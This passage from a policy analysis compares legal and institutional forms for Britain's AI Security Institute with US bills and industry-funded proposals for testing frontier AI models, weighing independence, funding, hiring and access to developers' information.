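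The other drawback is less openness. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ, but takes most of its evidence in private. Readers can often check the centre's public advice against the work of security companies that study the same attacks. They can't check a test of an unreleased model this way, so AISI would need more public trust than the centre does, while explaining less.

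### A state-owned company

The National Physical Laboratory maintains Britain's measurement standards, such as the second and the kilogram, and calibrates instruments for industry. A government-owned company has run it since 2015. Before then, the outsourcing firm Serco ran it under contract for about 20 years. Ministers made both arrangements without an act of Parliament.

Being a company mainly protects the laboratory's freedom to manage itself. The laboratory employs its own scientists, who are not civil servants, and sells services to customers. Its directors owe legal duties to the company, but company law lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority, and the government holds all the shares. A minister therefore has more power over these directors than over the chair of the OBR.

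The laboratory's reputation for neutrality comes instead from comparison with other countries' laboratories. They all measure the same object, or copies of it, and publish their results side by side, so a laboratory that produced convenient figures would soon stand out. AISI and its foreign counterparts could likewise run one agreed test on the same model and publish every institute's result. The comparison would be less exact, because developers change their models and testers disagree about what to measure, but it would give outsiders evidence about AISI's neutrality that doesn't depend on its legal form.

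Selling services would suit AISI less well, because its main customers would be the few developers it tests. The measurement laboratory gets most of its money from the government and has many customers, so it can risk annoying one of them.

### Freedom over pay

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the only one of the five bodies that Parliament designed largely around hiring unusual people. Under its 2022 act, it employs its own staff and sets their pay. It recruits programme directors for a few years at a time, gives each a large budget and lets them choose projects that may well fail.

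The act also protects ARIA from closure. A minister can't dissolve it until ten years after the act became law, and must then make regulations to do so. On paper, this is stronger protection than most statutory bodies have, although Parliament could still pass another act. Ministers appoint ARIA's chair and can give it directions on national security. The act doesn't guarantee ARIA's grant, so a minister could still leave it without enough money to operate.

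ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act removes some paperwork and lets researchers discuss ideas without worrying about requests. Open-government campaigners objected during the bill's passage, pointing out that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the American agency that inspired ARIA, has to answer such requests under US law. AISI would gain little from the same exemption, because the Act's existing exemptions already protect most of what developers share. The public would also lose access to information about AISI's tests, which matter to it in a way that an early research project usually doesn't. ARIA's freedom over pay would be more useful to AISI.

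### A basis in law for the American institute

American supporters of the institute now called CAISI have tried since 2024 to establish it in law. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) called on Congress to authorise it permanently and give it "well-compensated, nonpartisan technical experts". The paper compared the institute's work with NIST's testing of facial recognition algorithms. Since 2017, developers have voluntarily submitted algorithms to NIST, which ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. This is a good precedent for useful voluntary testing inside a ministry, but facial recognition developers want a high ranking to show customers. An AI developer gains much less from a test of whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

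In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft known as the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft included an older bipartisan bill to establish CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, ten times the American institute's funding for 2024–25. It would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and given it a "quasi-regulatory" role, administering new transparency rules and overseeing private auditors known as independent verification organisations.

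A statute of this kind would have made the centre harder to abolish, but would have done little to keep politicians out of its work. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* places CAISI within the Department of Commerce. A director who owes the job to the secretary would struggle to refuse an informal instruction, such as the request, described in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), to report to a White House office. The draft would have helped more with hiring, because it would have let the centre pay technical experts above the general federal scale.

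Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill on 25 June to put the centre into law. Four weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which instead gave almost every duty to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and did not mention CAISI.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the July text, objected that the bill created the under secretary's post in a single line of its definitions. The commerce secretary would choose this under secretary without Senate confirmation, whereas the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill had dropped the $100 million and the special pay, and allowed the office only very limited fees. The under secretary would still have had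 180 days to write rules for the whole industry.

That criticism is convincing about capacity. An official with great legal responsibility and no engineers would have to rely on someone else's judgement, most likely that of the auditors or developers. Senate confirmation would have helped less with independence, since the president could still dismiss the under secretary.

### Private auditors or government testers?

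The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dealt with independence mainly by setting rules for private auditors. To get a licence, an auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it would lose the licence if a later change compromised that independence. It would also have to report where its money came from. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would need the auditors' assessments, so the auditors would have very few clients.

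*Congress moves at tech pace*, another commentary on that version, welcomes a requirement that the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the companies, which it sees as a lesson from finance. The bill had no similar check on political influence over auditors, even though the under secretary would grant and revoke their licences. An auditor whose reports annoyed the administration might therefore worry about losing its licence.

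By December 2026 Congress had three main proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. All three would put a new regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would do the testing and how much a developer would have to prove before release:

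| Bill | Who tests models | Rule before release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs the government's approval | Officials could use approval to favour or punish a developer |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

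The SAFE AI Act would give the government the deepest access. Government evaluators would test models before a developer used them internally and again before public release. The earlier test matters because a developer can use a powerful model in its own research for months before anyone outside sees it. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's models became more capable, or require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three, but think 18 months is a very long wait at the current pace of progress.

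The embedded evaluators would also be hard to hire. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers but includes no budget for the regulator and no protection for its head. Beyer was still asking experts for comments on the text, so the sponsors could add both.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate every leading model before release, but the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's money and staff. The institute also questions whether the government needs private auditors. It argues that with roughly five leading developers, government testers could be quicker and more independent than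 an audit industry that doesn't yet exist.

Private auditors can pay staff more than the government can, but a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. If developers paid into a shared fund and the clearinghouse assigned the work, an evaluator would have less reason to please any one company.

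Other critics wanted stronger rules. A safety group thought the June draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a September coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the Senate to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits.

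The American bills are almost the opposite of Britain's 2024 plan for AISI. Peter Kyle promised a statutory body with some distance from ministers but without a regulator's powers. The bills would create a statutory regulator under a member of the president's cabinet. They would require developers to cooperate, but would also make political interference more harmful, because the officials under pressure could block a company's product.

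### An industry-funded examiner

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for leading AI models. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokers. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan and that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was involved. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes both plans.

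FINRA is a private organization, but brokers that deal with the public generally have to join it. They pay its fees and obey its rules, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the rules and hears appeals. FINRA can pay market salaries, and its chief executive earns more than $2 million a year. Its board has more public representatives than industry representatives.

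Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. This would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to take part to release a model in the United States.

The plan would make hiring easier than in a ministry, and the body's budget would not depend on the next election. Developers might also explain their methods more freely to experts they had helped to choose. The Tony Blair Institute had also seen a strong case for exploring having industry contribute to the cost of safety testing, but not for letting industry run the testing body.

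The first objection is to the funding. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the arrangement with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. They warn that even a board with a public majority can drift towards the industry as its public members acquire new interests. Another reason for caution is that Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud for many years, had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor.

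The small number of developers makes this worse. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can lose one without much harm. If five developers shared AISI's £66 million budget equally, each would pay £13.2 million, and one developer's refusal would cost the institute a fifth of its income. A legal duty to pay would solve that problem, but the body would still have only five companies to deal with in the industry.

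National security is a further difficulty. A body with early access to every leading model would quickly hold some secrets about weapons that foreign spies would want, whereas FINRA's examinations produce no such secrets. A private body would need close help from the intelligence agencies, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy worry that it could become a subsidiary of those agencies without the usual legal controls. Allied governments might also refuse to accept an American body funded by American companies as an international judge.

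One proposal would separate writing safety specifications, building the testing equipment and carrying out evaluations. Developers could pay for shared testing tools, but no industry money would go to the people who decide what "safe" means. This division is sensible because a company has less to gain from influencing a common software tool than from influencing the pass mark. Evaluators would still need guaranteed access.

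The administration has so far relied on voluntary commitments and pressure. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes an October agreement between the White House and leading developers as a path towards self-regulation. Londono thought it a positive step that left other questions unanswered. By early December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the White House had also given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor in a hurry to win that work would be in a weak position to demand full access.

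### Five options for a body like AISI

The table compares five forms AISI could take. The first is its present one, as a unit in the Cabinet Office. The second would keep it there but protect it with an act. That act could copy the parliamentary veto over the OBR's chair and ARIA's protection from closure, and add a right to publish test results and a criminal penalty for leaking developers' secrets. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is a partial precedent, since it belongs to a ministry but the law requires its investigations to be independent.

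The third option is an executive agency, and the fourth is a statutory non-departmental public body under the ordinary pay guidance. The fifth is a private body like FINRA. The first four are defined without a legal right to test models, because Parliament could add that right to any of them.

| Option | Information from developers | Neutrality | Hiring | Secret expertise | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
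| Ministry unit | Good: leading developers already share most new models early | Poor: a minister who promotes AI can redirect it | Fair: special allowances help, but officials can withdraw them | Good: staff can easily consult defence and intelligence colleagues | None: it exists |
| Ministry unit with statutory protections | Good: same access, with a penalty for leaks | Fair: it can publish freely, but its host still buys AI | Fair: recruits could rely on the right to publish, but pay limits remain | Good: it keeps its present partners | One to two years: it needs an act |
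| Executive agency | Good: little changes, because it is legally part of the department | Poor: it has its own chief executive, but ministers still direct it | Fair: its staff remain civil servants | Good: the defence laboratory already has this form | Several months: it needs approvals but no act |
| Full arm's-length body | Good, perhaps slightly better: it can promise not to share details with ministers | Good towards ministers, unchanged towards developers | Fair to good: it can hire directly, but pay guidance applies | Fair: it needs written agreements with its partners | About two years: ARIA took almost 23 months from bill to opening |
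| Industry-funded body | Fair: members may speak freely, but can leave unless the law stops them | Poor: the companies pay their examiner | Good: it can offer market salaries | Poor: it would have to build secure links with government from outside | Months if voluntary, two years or more if compulsory |

The ratings for information hardly differ because the leading developers already cooperate with an institute that has the weakest legal form. The gap would widen in favour of the arm's-length body if a developer fell out with ministers.

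The neutrality ratings depend on the host department. A unit with statutory protections would look more neutral in a department that did not lead the government's adoption of AI, and the prime minister could move it there by announcement. The Home Office is one candidate, since it already works with AISI on criminal misuse. But it also buys and uses technology for policing and border control, and AISI might come under pressure there to neglect risks that have little to do with crime.

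The hiring ratings apply if the usual limits on pay remain. If the arm's-length body had ARIA's freedom over pay and enough money to use it, it would rate as good on hiring. With the same freedom and money, a ministry unit with statutory protections might too.

A new body can also start work before its act passes, as the OBR did. George Osborne, then chancellor, announced it in May 2010. It published its first forecast a month later, and its act became law in March 2011. But the OBR at first worked from the Treasury's building, and in summer 2010 it published some employment forecasts early, just before prime minister's questions, where they helped David Cameron. Critics accused it of serving the government, and it later moved out.
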